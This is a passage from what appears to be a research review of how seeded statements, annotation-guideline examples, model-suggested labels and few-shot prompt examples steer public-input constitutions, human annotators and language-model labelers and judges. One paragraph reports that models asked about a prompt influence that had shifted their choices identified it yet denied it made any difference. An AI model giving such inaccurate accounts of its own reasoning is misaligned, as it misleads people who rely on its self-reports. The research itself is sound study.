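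The ideas in the surviving seeds, except those about torture and slavery, would probably have reached the constitution anyway, in somewhat different words. Participants wrote that AI should not encourage racism, should never harm anyone, should not wish to eradicate humans and should never provide misinformation. They also proposed principles against abusive and violent behavior, which largely overlap with the seed on threats and aggression. None of the other principles mentions torture or slavery.

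This supports Huang and colleagues' view of the direct effect, but it assumes that participants would have written the same statements without the seeds. Huang and colleagues' argument about exposure is relevant to that assumption.

### What people saw before they wrote

Under the 30-vote minimum, the first participant had to vote on all 21 seeds before writing anything. Seeds made up at least half of the list until participants had added 21 statements, so Huang and colleagues are right that only early voters were likely to see mostly seeds.

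Later participants still saw some seeds. If 21 of 275 statements are seeds and a person votes on 30 drawn at random, she sees an average of 30 × 21/275 = 2.3 seeds and has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one. Huang and colleagues don't make clear whether the 275 include the seeds. If the seeds are additional, the average is 2.1 and the chance is about 90%.

These figures are for someone who arrives at the very end, when exposure to the seeds is lowest. If the moderators approved each statement as soon as it came in, and each author had already voted on 30 random statements, an author would have seen about six seeds on average across the 254 statements that participants added, with about a 30% chance of having seen any particular seed.

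The real figures must differ somewhat because Polis shows new statements more often, which lowers exposure to seeds, but also shows popular statements more often, which raises exposure to seeds that people like. Slow moderation would have increased exposure to seeds by keeping the list of statements short for longer.

Two seeds among 30 statements probably had little influence. In the experiments on toys and imaginary creatures, people saw only three examples, whereas a late participant here also saw about 28 statements from other people. But the seeds could also have influenced late participants indirectly, if early participants copied the seeds' style and later ones modeled their rules on those early statements.

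Given the 30% figure, a participant who wrote about racism had probably not seen the seed about it, so the idea is more likely to have been her own. But people who had seen the seed may have been more likely to write about racism, so more than 30% of those who wrote about it could have seen the seed.

Three of the failed seeds show how counting surviving wording can miss an indirect effect. The seed about balancing both sides of political issues failed, but a principle about balanced information that reflects all sides passed. The seed about conspiracy theories failed, but a principle against misinformation mentions them. The seed saying that an AI shouldn't act as if it had a human identity failed, but there is a principle that the AI should identify itself as an AI. Participants may have taken up a subject from a seed and written a version that others liked better. They may equally have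 thought of these subjects on their own, since all three were in the news in 2023.

Huang and colleagues released their anonymized data, both before and after cleaning, which might help settle the question. Polis exports normally record who wrote each statement, and who voted on what and when. Because the software draws statements partly at random, some participants saw the seed about conspiracy theories before writing, while others who arrived at about the same time did not. If the first group wrote about conspiracy theories more often, the seed probably had an indirect effect. The comparison should include the statements that moderators rejected, since near-copies of a seed would mostly be among them. The comparison could still miss a small effect, because only about one late participant in nine would have seen any particular seed.

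### The overlap with Anthropic's constitution

Huang and colleagues found that the public constitution and Anthropic's own shared roughly 50% of their concepts. They labeled every principle with a one- or two-word summary, looked for matches and discussed the doubtful cases. One borderline match paired the public's principle about sexual harassment with Anthropic's principle about responses that are "negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful".

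The seeds directly explain only a little of this overlap, which is mostly in principles that participants wrote. If half of the 75 public principles match something in Anthropic's constitution, that makes about 37. Without the five that came from Anthropic through seeds, about 32 of 70 still match, or 46%.

The overlap, however, is not evidence that the public arrived at Anthropic's values independently. Anthropic gives two examples of public principles that resemble its own. The team adapted the first, about human rights, from Anthropic's constitution and used it as a seed. A participant seems to have written the second, about misinformation and conspiracy theories, but from the start the list included a seed about conspiracy theories, also adapted from Anthropic's constitution.

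Short labels also make matches easier to find. Almost any set of rules for a chatbot will include honesty, respect and avoiding harm, so two groups with quite different values could still share many labels. To judge whether 50% is high, researchers would need a comparison, such as the overlap between two public constitutions that began with different seeds.

The differences between the documents are better evidence of what participants contributed. The public constitution covers accessibility for people with disabilities, clear and concise answers, asking for clarification and promoting good mental health, none of which appear in the 21 seeds. Some principles, such as choosing the response with "the least jealousy towards humans", are so unlike the seeds that it's hard to imagine anyone borrowing them.

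### When seeds count as public opinion

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of language understanding (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and math (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories they tested. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about disabilities may explain why bias on that subject fell so much. Participants wrote that principle, so its effect can't be attributed to the seeds.

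They also asked both models about a rule against giving information without high confidence in it. The public model agreed with the rule, while the other replied that it didn't make value judgments. Huang and colleagues use this to illustrate how behavior followed from the public constitution, but the rule had been one of the team's seeds. The example shows that the constitution affected the model, but it is much weaker evidence that the public did.

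The research team's examples of statements that failed show the same confusion. The team describes two seeds, one about the common good and one about individual liberty, as conflicting "public statements" that lacked consensus. The disagreement was real, since the two groups voted differently. But the team had written both statements, and nobody can tell from the votes whether participants would have raised the issue themselves.

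Both models were experiments. At the time, Claude used a constitution that Anthropic employees had curated, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies don't seem to have meaningfully adopted efforts to make alignment more democratic. The seeds have spread more easily through research. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 185 principles for training language models. They left out the finished public constitution because researchers had modified its wording, and instead used the 20 statements that participants had agreed with most and the 20 they had disagreed with most. *C3AI* describes these statements as coming directly from the public.

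Four of the 20 most popular statements were seeds, which concerned threats, harm, torture and danger to humanity. If seeds had been no more popular than other statements, one or two would have been among those 20. A shorter constitution of just those 20 statements would have been 20% seeds instead of 12%. At least nine of the 20 least popular statements were also seeds, including those on democracy, free speech and marginalized communities.

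Kyrychenko and colleagues don't explain whether they ranked statements by the number of votes or by the percentage. If they used the number, seeds would tend to fill both lists simply because they had been available longest. Either way, Anthropic and its partner had written at least 13 of the 40 statements that a later study treated as the public's own.

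## Do examples in annotation guidelines steer annotators?

Unlike Anthropic's seeds, examples in annotation guidelines can affect results only indirectly, by changing what annotators write or how they judge. The evidence is clearest for annotators who write new items, such as test questions for a language model. For annotators who judge existing material, researchers have mostly varied other parts of the task or shown annotators a model's answer to the item they were judging.

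### Annotators who write

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for language models. Crowdworkers had written the questions after reading guidelines with about eight examples on average. For each guideline, the researchers identified the wording its examples shared most often, usually two to four words. On average, this wording appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the crowdworkers' questions. Parmar and colleagues call this carry-over "instruction bias".

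The averages count one benchmark, MC-TACO, five times because it has five parts. If each benchmark is counted once, the averages calculated from the published table are about 65% of examples and 58% of questions, so the pattern is still very common.

MC-TACO tests common sense about time, and one part covers how long events last. The guideline for that part gave three example questions, which asked how long Jack played basketball, did his homework and took to get a visa, and all three began with "how long did". Crowdworkers could have asked about an event's duration or for how much time it went on, but 87.6% of their questions used "how long" followed by a verb such as "did" or "was".

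One objection is that "how long" is the normal way to ask about duration in English. The shared pattern in several other benchmarks was "what" followed by "is", "was" or a similar verb, and people would start many questions that way without any examples. In one of these benchmarks, MultiRC, only 14% of the guideline's examples had this pattern, compared with about 40% of the questions. Parmar and colleagues count this as crowdworkers amplifying the pattern, but it may just be a common phrase that the examples used less often than people normally do.

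To test whether examples cause the repetition, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for MC-TACO and for Quoref, a benchmark about working out who or what a text refers to. One version of the instructions had examples and the other had none:

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration questions with "how long" | 68% | 38% |
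| Quoref questions with "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Different patterns in the duration questions | 4 | 10 |
| Different patterns in the Quoref questions | 5 | 9 |

This is the best evidence that examples cause instruction bias, but the experiment was very small. The percentages suggest that each came from 50 questions, so the same ten students may have written both sets. If they saw the examples first, they could have remembered some of the wording, and the experiment would understate the effect. Parmar and colleagues don't report the order of the two sets or how they assigned the students. The experiment helps address the objection about normal English, since 38% of the duration questions used "how long" without any prompting. Comparing the examples with the finished benchmark therefore exaggerates their effect, though a large part of it seems to be real.

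The experiment measured wording, which matters less for values than subject does. Suppose an organizer asks people to write dilemmas for testing a chatbot. If all the examples begin "Should the AI", it does little harm for the dilemmas to begin that way too. It would be worse if all the examples were about medicine and hardly anyone wrote about work or family. The DROP benchmark provides weak evidence that examples may steer subject too. "How many" followed by a word such as "yards", "touchdowns" or "years" appeared in 70% of its guideline's examples and 62.5% of its questions. But people wrote these questions about passages they had been given, and a passage about football would lead to questions about touchdowns anyway.

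Instruction bias also affected the models of the time. Parmar and colleagues trained two older language models, T5 and BART, only on questions that had the guideline's pattern. They scored the models' answers with F1, which is lower when an answer omits part of the correct answer or adds something wrong. On the six benchmarks where they tested two sizes of T5, the smaller model averaged 52.6 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 44.0 on those without it. The larger one averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on both kinds of question narrowed the gap to about five points for the smaller model and one point for the larger. Size made less difference with BART. Current models are vastly larger and learn from far more text, so we can't infer from these gaps how much instruction bias would affect them. Even so, a benchmark that mostly repeats its guideline's examples tests less than it seems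 to, regardless of the model.

A single word in a guideline can have this effect. In *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, Hansen and Søgaard (2021) studied conversations in which one crowdworker, playing a digital assistant, asked another about their taste in movies. According to *Lla-VAP* (2024), which uses the same collection of 502 conversations, the assistants had to ask questions designed to influence users' wording as little as possible. But the guidelines used the word "like", and Hansen and Søgaard found that this biased the conversations toward that word.

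A model trained to spot preferences in these conversations did 5.3 percentage points worse when Hansen and Søgaard replaced "like" with a phrase that meant the same. Its performance fell by 13.2% on data from elsewhere, but that data may have differed in other ways, so the 5.3-point drop is better evidence of the word's effect. Hansen and Søgaard call this guideline bias, which is broader than instruction bias because it doesn't require an example. In a second set of dialogues, the order of the instructions also biased the data.

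The movie conversations are unusually close to value elicitation because their purpose was to find out what people prefer. Unlike a written survey, they also involved assistants, who could pass the guideline's wording on in their questions, so users could pick it up without seeing the guideline. An organizer who checked only what participants saw would not learn that the wording came from the guideline.

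### Annotators who judge

Even annotators who only choose labels, and so can't copy an example's wording, can copy the standard behind it. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The tutorial explained that a tweet about someone else's hate speech isn't hate speech itself. Its example, which Kern and colleagues classed as offensive language, was a tweet asking why people weren't boycotting a team with a racist name. Many people would find a complaint about racism neither hateful nor offensive. An annotator who followed the example would label similar complaints as offensive whatever she thought of them.

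Kern and colleagues gave all 917 annotators the same definitions and examples, so nobody knows how many the examples steered. The researchers varied only the layout and order of the task, and randomly assigned people to five versions. When annotators labeled hate speech and offensive language on one screen, they found hate speech in 26.8% of cases. When they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language, the figure was 33.5%. The rate for offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across the versions. Models trained on the labels from each version also made different predictions. Kern and colleagues call these effects on labels and models annotation sensitivity.

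The experiment is therefore evidence that the same examples can lead to noticeably different results when the screens differ, not that examples steer judgments. To compare two sets of examples, an organizer has to keep everything else the same, including the order of the questions.

Definitions can also change which groups seem to disagree. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had 1,013 Americans decide whether sentences about cloning and the minimum wage were arguments (*The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, 2022). The annotators were balanced by gender and politics, and each used one of four guidelines adapted from earlier research. Under the loosest guideline, any opinionated claim counted as an argument, while the strictest required evidence for or against the topic.

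Under the least demanding guideline, the labels of liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly, nor did those of men and women. Under each of the other three, both differences were significant, and conservative men were especially likely to call a sentence an argument. A researcher who used only one guideline could therefore have concluded that politics matters or that it doesn't, depending on the guideline. Even under the least demanding one, liberals and conservatives often disagreed about which sentences were arguments, although they accepted a similar share.

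The four guidelines came from different research teams and differed in several ways, so Jakobsen and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the examples. But they ruled out a simple explanation based on difficulty, because the group differences didn't grow steadily as the guidelines became more demanding. Their result resembles that of the job survey, where men and women seemed to want different things only when they chose from a card.

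The closest test of detailed guidance comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement depended heavily on the instructions:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
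| Asked whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but the short definition did not increase it. If annotators given the detailed guidelines had personal views that differed as much as those in the other two groups, they could hardly have reached 94% agreement unless many of them set those views aside. The experiment tested the guidelines as a whole, so the rules may have contributed more to the agreement than any examples did. None of these studies gave everyone the same rules and changed only the examples, which would settle the question.

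### When a model suggests the label

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025, describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels proposed by a language model. It argues that this shift builds anchoring into the data, because confirming a plausible label takes less effort than finding a reason to reject it. A suggested label can also influence an annotator more directly than an example in a guideline, because she doesn't have to work out how it applies to her item and can select it as her answer.

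The strongest evidence is a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their plan in advance. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave 410 crowdworkers excerpts from community conversations, mainly ones in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The crowdworkers marked which themes from a list each excerpt contained, such as mistrust or wanting to get back to normal. Some saw themes suggested by GPT-4, a model released in 2023, while others saw no suggestions. Five people labeled each excerpt, and the researchers calculated how many of GPT-4's labels the people had also chosen:

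| Share of GPT-4's labels chosen by | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of the five annotators | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover suggestions shown as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, and as highlighted answers. At the usual threshold of three annotators, the results differed by only a few percentage points, so telling people that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce their influence. All five annotators chose GPT-4's label most often when it was already highlighted.

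The suggestions also changed which motives annotators found in the conversations. Without suggestions, annotators found people basing their vaccination decision on data in 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive on the list. With text suggestions, they found it in 19 of the same excerpts. If an organizer sorted the public's comments about AI this way, a value could look almost five times as common because a model had suggested it.

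GPT-4's suggestions didn't save annotators time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though they also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the difference. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but Schroeder and colleagues found no change in how often people failed basic comprehension checks.

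Testing a model against labels from people who saw its suggestions can also make it look better than it is, because those labels partly reflect the model's own output. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 47 out of 100 when the researchers compared its labels with those of people who had worked alone, and 79 when they used labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

This evidence doesn't prove that the annotators were anchored in the strict sense, meaning that they started at the model's answer and adjusted. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins points out that people may instead defer to an AI unless they see a clear reason not to. The annotators may also have overlooked a theme and recognized it once the model mentioned it. For example, in a project described in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked what a text implies about a person, such as being male or vegetarian. In large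 batches, the labels they chose were nearly always right, but for most attributes they missed many that applied, and a model caught some of these. For later labels, the project's researchers let annotators judge first and showed them the model's answer afterward, so that it could remind them of labels they had missed without influencing their first judgment.

When people give a subjective label or a survey opinion, it is hard to tell whether an example reminded them of a view they already held or changed their view. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, avoided this problem by using questions with right answers. They showed 2,784 people emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, and asked whether the figures were correct. Everyone saw suggested figures, so the experiment measured what made people accept wrong ones, not how much the suggestions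 changed their answers overall.

Participants caught about 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they couldn't spot without applying the definitions in the instructions. Labeling values is more like applying a definition than checking digits, so people may be worse at noticing a model's wrong labels. Participants also rejected fewer figures if they had to supply the correct one, and those with a favorable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference, much as paying people for accuracy hadn't reduced anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Beck and colleagues had expected early impressions to last, but it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong.

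Other recent studies found smaller effects than Schroeder and colleagues did, or different ones:

- For a hate speech dataset described in *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), annotators agreed about equally with a model's hints (kappa of 0.59) and without them (0.57). This has been taken as a sign that the hints had a negligible influence, but kappa shows whether people agree with each other, not whether they have all moved toward the model. The same annotators had also worked with hints before, and may have learned the model's standards by then.
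- In a pilot with 18 people who labeled ambiguous videos, *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* reports that suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made the labels more consistent. The labels stayed about as close to a human consensus as before.
- *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) covers a task in which linguists' categories describe the kind of situation a word evokes. People who corrected a model's labels used a wider range of categories per document than people who worked alone. They mostly kept the model's labels but added many of their own.

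These results make it hard to accept Munir and colleagues' view that checking a model's labels generally removes people's own voices. The effect's size probably depends on how much room the task leaves for interpretation and how easily people can add to the suggestions. Choosing themes for a conversation leaves plenty of room for interpretation, as would sorting the values in people's comments about AI, so the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues is the best guide to that kind of work. However, its annotators were crowdworkers with no connection to the community, and people who know the subject well might reject more suggestions.

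### Specification or distortion

Whether steering annotators is a problem depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which people apply one view spelled out in the guideline, from descriptive annotation, which records what the annotators themselves believe. A social media company training a filter to enforce its rules needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people consider hateful needs descriptive ones.

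The guideline that marks a chatbot's lock-picking explanation as "acceptable" could affect annotators identically in two projects, yet be useful in one and distort the results of the other. If a company has decided that its chatbot may explain such things, the example is part of the specification, and the company wants annotators to reason from it to cases like hot-wiring a car. The example distorts the results when a researcher is asking what the public thinks a chatbot should explain, because it answers part of the question before the annotators can.

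The purpose also determines how to interpret disagreement. In prescriptive work, disagreement means the guideline is unclear or someone has misapplied it, so a kappa of 0.78 is a good result. In descriptive work, the same figure could mean that people share a view or that the instructions kept them from expressing different ones. An organizer who edits a guideline until annotators agree is making a prescriptive dataset, even if she wanted to learn what people think.

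Descriptive annotation also has problems. Annotators given no examples or definition of "harmful" may disagree because they understand the word differently, not because their values differ. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that organizers can't easily tell a difference in beliefs from a mistake. Representing a population also takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, while many datasets have only a few. With a prescriptive guideline, organizers at least put their view in writing, where outsiders can read and challenge it.

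Röttger and colleagues think most datasets in their field were built without an explicit choice between descriptive and prescriptive annotation. The labels then neither follow one standard consistently nor record a range of beliefs that anyone can interpret. Asking the public what an AI should value is descriptive by definition, but the people who sort or rate the public's answers may be following a prescriptive guideline, as may annotators who compare a model's answers. If a researcher later treats those annotators' choices as a record of human preferences, her findings will partly reflect the view that the guideline told them to apply.

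## Do examples in a prompt steer a language model's labels?

A language model that sorts people's answers can't ask the organizer what a category means. It has to rely on its training and on the prompt. Suppose an organizer wants to know whether people would prefer a cautious chatbot or a helpful one, and gives a model this few-shot prompt:

> Does the writer want the chatbot to be cautious or helpful?
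>
> "It should refuse if anyone could get hurt." Label: cautious
>
> "Stop lecturing me and answer the question." Label: helpful
>
> "It should send people with chest pain to a doctor." Label: cautious
>
> "It should tell me the usual dose and let me decide." Label:

The model fills in the last label. The organizer chose the three example comments and their labels. Someone else might call sending a person to a doctor "helpful" rather than "cautious". She also used "cautious" twice and "helpful" once, and put a "cautious" example last. Any of these choices could affect how the model labels the fourth comment and thousands of others.

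### Copying common and recent labels

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, described three biases in GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Two of them come from the examples in the prompt. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the label most common among the examples. Recency bias is a tendency to give labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. When a small version of GPT-3 was given three positive movie reviews followed by a negative one, it labeled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were.

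Common-token bias is a model's tendency to choose words that appear often in the text it learned from. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". In the chatbot prompt, "helpful" might have an advantage over "cautious" just because people write it more often.

The small GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4% depending only on the order of the same four example reviews. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of two positive and two negative examples, so an imbalance of labels couldn't explain the differences in accuracy. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy. Others gave about 50%, mostly because the model gave nearly every review the same label. An order that worked well for one model could also work badly for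 another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest version of GPT-2, an older model, and 51.6% with the next largest.

The largest GPT-3 was much steadier on movie reviews, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across prompts. The standard deviation was 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, a task that is probably closer to labeling values.

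### Why wrong labels often did little harm

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones. They tested six models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Accuracy usually fell by no more than five points, and the models still did better than without examples. Using the right set of labels and the right kind of text in the examples mattered more. When the researchers replaced the labels with random English words, models that had to produce the label themselves lost 5 to 16 points.

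This result and the evidence that models copy labels can both be true, because the experiments measured different things. Min and colleagues averaged their results over several random selections of examples, usually 16 at a time, and drew the random labels by giving each real label an equal chance. A prompt with too many positive labels would therefore tend to cancel out another with too many negative ones. Zhao, Lu and their colleagues measured how much individual prompts differed from each other. Random labels could do little harm on average while any single prompt still favors one answer.

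An organizer normally uses one prompt, so the variation between prompts matters more to her than the average. Her mistakes are also unlikely to be random. If she thinks that admitting ignorance is humility rather than honesty, all her examples will probably reflect that. The closest test of such consistent mistakes used examples whose labels were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples, but in the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10% of its performance.

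The tasks also used labels that the models had already learned. A model learns in training what a positive review is, so the examples mainly indicate which task to do. Training can't teach it in the same way how a particular organizer distinguishes honesty from humility.

### Correcting a prompt's bias

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The organizer keeps the examples but replaces the comment with something empty, such as "N/A", and checks how likely the model is to give each label. An unbiased prompt should make positive and negative equally likely. With one of their prompts, which had one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive.

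Suppose the chatbot prompt gives an empty comment a probability of 0.7 for "cautious" and 0.3 for "helpful". It then gives a real comment 0.6 and 0.4, so the model would label it "cautious". To calibrate, the organizer divides each probability for the real comment by the one for the empty comment:

cautious: 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86

helpful: 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33

She then divides both results by their sum, 2.19, so that they add up to 1. This gives about 0.39 for "cautious" and 0.61 for "helpful", so the label changes to "helpful". With two labels, calibration amounts to raising the probability threshold for "cautious" from 0.5 to 0.7.

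Calibration improved average accuracy by up to 30 points in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Lu and colleagues also found that it helped considerably, but accuracy still depended heavily on the order of the examples. The model's response to an empty comment may also be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes two later methods. One uses random words from the task's own texts, and the other, batch calibration, estimates the bias from a batch of items. Batch calibration needs particular care with public opinion, because if 80% of people really do want a cautious chatbot, a method that expects both labels to be about equally common could mistake their view for a bias in the prompt.

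### Smaller effects on accuracy in newer models

The order of examples now affects accuracy much less. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models with ten sets of examples in ten different orders. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when only the examples changed. For GPT-5 nano, a small model, they were 2.3 and 2.0 points. Lu and colleagues had reported a standard deviation of 10.7 points for the small GPT-3 on movie reviews.

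Better models may not be the only reason for the improvement. Li and colleagues used at least eight examples per prompt, with the same number for each label in the sorting tasks, while Lu and colleagues mostly used four. The newer study also covered different tasks, such as news topics and math problems, and did not test any full-size commercial models.

An organizer counting opinions can get different results from two equally accurate prompts. Suppose each prompt mislabels 10% of all comments, but one wrongly labels all of those "cautious" and the other wrongly labels all of those "helpful". The share of people who seem to want caution would then differ by 20 points.

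Researchers who use models for subjective labels take some precautions. *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) used equal numbers of subjective and objective sentences in its prompt to avoid favoring either label. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) describes building prompts from the examples that annotators disagreed about most and asking the model for the probability of each label instead of a single answer. Even with balanced labels, however, the examples can reflect some people's judgments more than others'. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) notes that a few random examples may make a model more accurate while leaving a bias toward some demographic groups' views.

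### One-sided examples and moral choices

The strongest evidence on moral content comes from Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked five models (GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B) which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in one characteristic, such as age or wealth. Some prompts included three examples of saving the same kind of person each time, even though that group was smaller. Other prompts included examples that favored the opposite kind.

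On average, the examples caused a 21-point change in how often models chose a group. This was the largest effect among seven kinds of influence, which also included the user's stated preference (16 points) and a vague rumor about what people prefer (7 points). Asking the same questions again without influence changed the results by about one point. Most of the significant effects went in the direction of the examples, but 9% went the other way.

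Reasoning before answering more than tripled the effect of examples, measured in log-odds, both on these choices and on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. It didn't strengthen the effect of appeals to emotion or to the user's preference. In their written reasoning, the models tended to dismiss social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule, which may explain the difference. DeepSeek, for instance, inferred from examples about wealth that the task gave priority to rich people. This resembles a survey respondent guessing what the organizer wants, and it may be what an organizer hopes for when she writes examples to explain her categories. A model that looks for a rule in the examples may also be more sensitive to wrong labels than the models Min and colleagues tested.

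The effect varied a lot. Examples barely changed GPT-5.2's choices about gender, nationality or wealth, but moved its choices about left- and right-handed people by around 25 points. They also had less influence on everyday dilemmas, where the examples always favored a value such as honesty or loyalty and the two options didn't name the values. Labeling people's comments is more like these dilemmas than like choosing whom to save, so 21 points is probably too high an estimate for a typical labeling task, especially if the examples are balanced.

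Examples can also affect whether a model answers at all. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B gave no valid answer 61.3% of the time when the examples favored rich people, compared with 14.6% when they favored poor people. An organizer who discarded the cases without valid answers would be left with a biased sample.

A model's own account is a poor check on whether a prompt influenced it. Blandfort and colleagues asked models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In trials where an influence had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the influence 78% of the time but denied that it had made any difference.

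Material that isn't meant as an example can also affect a model's judgments. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added emotional pictures and stories unrelated to the moral question, which shifted models' judgments by over 30% in some cases.

### Models as judges

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, as Anthropic does in Constitutional AI. Such a judge may see earlier grades as well as the answer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing grade. In one condition, the prompt presented the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, but the models weren't told that.

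| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts that passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell in every model except the last, where the change could be chance. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. The changes include the effect of calling the text a revision, so the earlier score doesn't fully explain them.

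It isn't clear that this is anchoring in the strict sense, where a lower number would pull the rating down further. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's rating fell from 5.00 to an average of 4.36, and whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. The model may have treated any failing score as evidence that the text had faults. On a summarization task, however, lower earlier scores led to lower ratings.

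Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels, using messages that a company had to check for prohibited content. GPT-4.1 labeled 167 of 219 messages correctly by itself. When the prompt included a wrong label from an earlier check, the model switched to that label in 17 of those 167 cases (10.2%). Telling the model to ignore earlier results prevented the average loss of accuracy on the labeling task but did not reduce the effect on the summarization ratings. Step-by-step analysis increased the drop in those ratings from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

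An earlier score or label for the same item is more like the suggestions GPT-4 gave crowdworkers than like a few-shot example. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies something closer to few-shot prompting and reports that the score attached to a reference answer substantially changed the scores a judge gave. Some developers use this effect deliberately. The method in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives the judge another answer that a model has already scored, so that ratings vary less between requests. The study compares good reference answers, bad ones and one of each. If the answers concern values, the choice of reference answer partly determines how strictly the judge scores them.

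### Anchoring tests on models

The questions psychologists use to produce anchoring in people also produce it in language models. The anchoring index is the difference between the answers given after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the answer moves as far as the anchor does. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6.

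*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has. It found a clear anchoring effect on 22% of the questions for Qwen3-235B, 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 27% for GPT-4o and about 60% for the smallest model. The two least affected models reason before answering. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found reasoning models less prone to anchoring in price negotiations. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce the influence of a number, although it increased the influence of examples in moral choices. Perhaps models that reason can disregard an irrelevant number but take three consistent examples as instructions.

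Whether the model already knows the answer makes an even bigger difference. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The index was exactly 0 for general knowledge questions, and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities that the model couldn't have known. Bose points out that relying on the anchor may be rational when the prompt contains no other information.

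Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models. Numbers that the prompt attributed to a random generator had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95. But GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer so many of the questions that the test shows little about how it would handle one it couldn't answer. A model's confidence may also matter. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which anchors swayed models when they were right but unsure, but not when they were confidently wrong.

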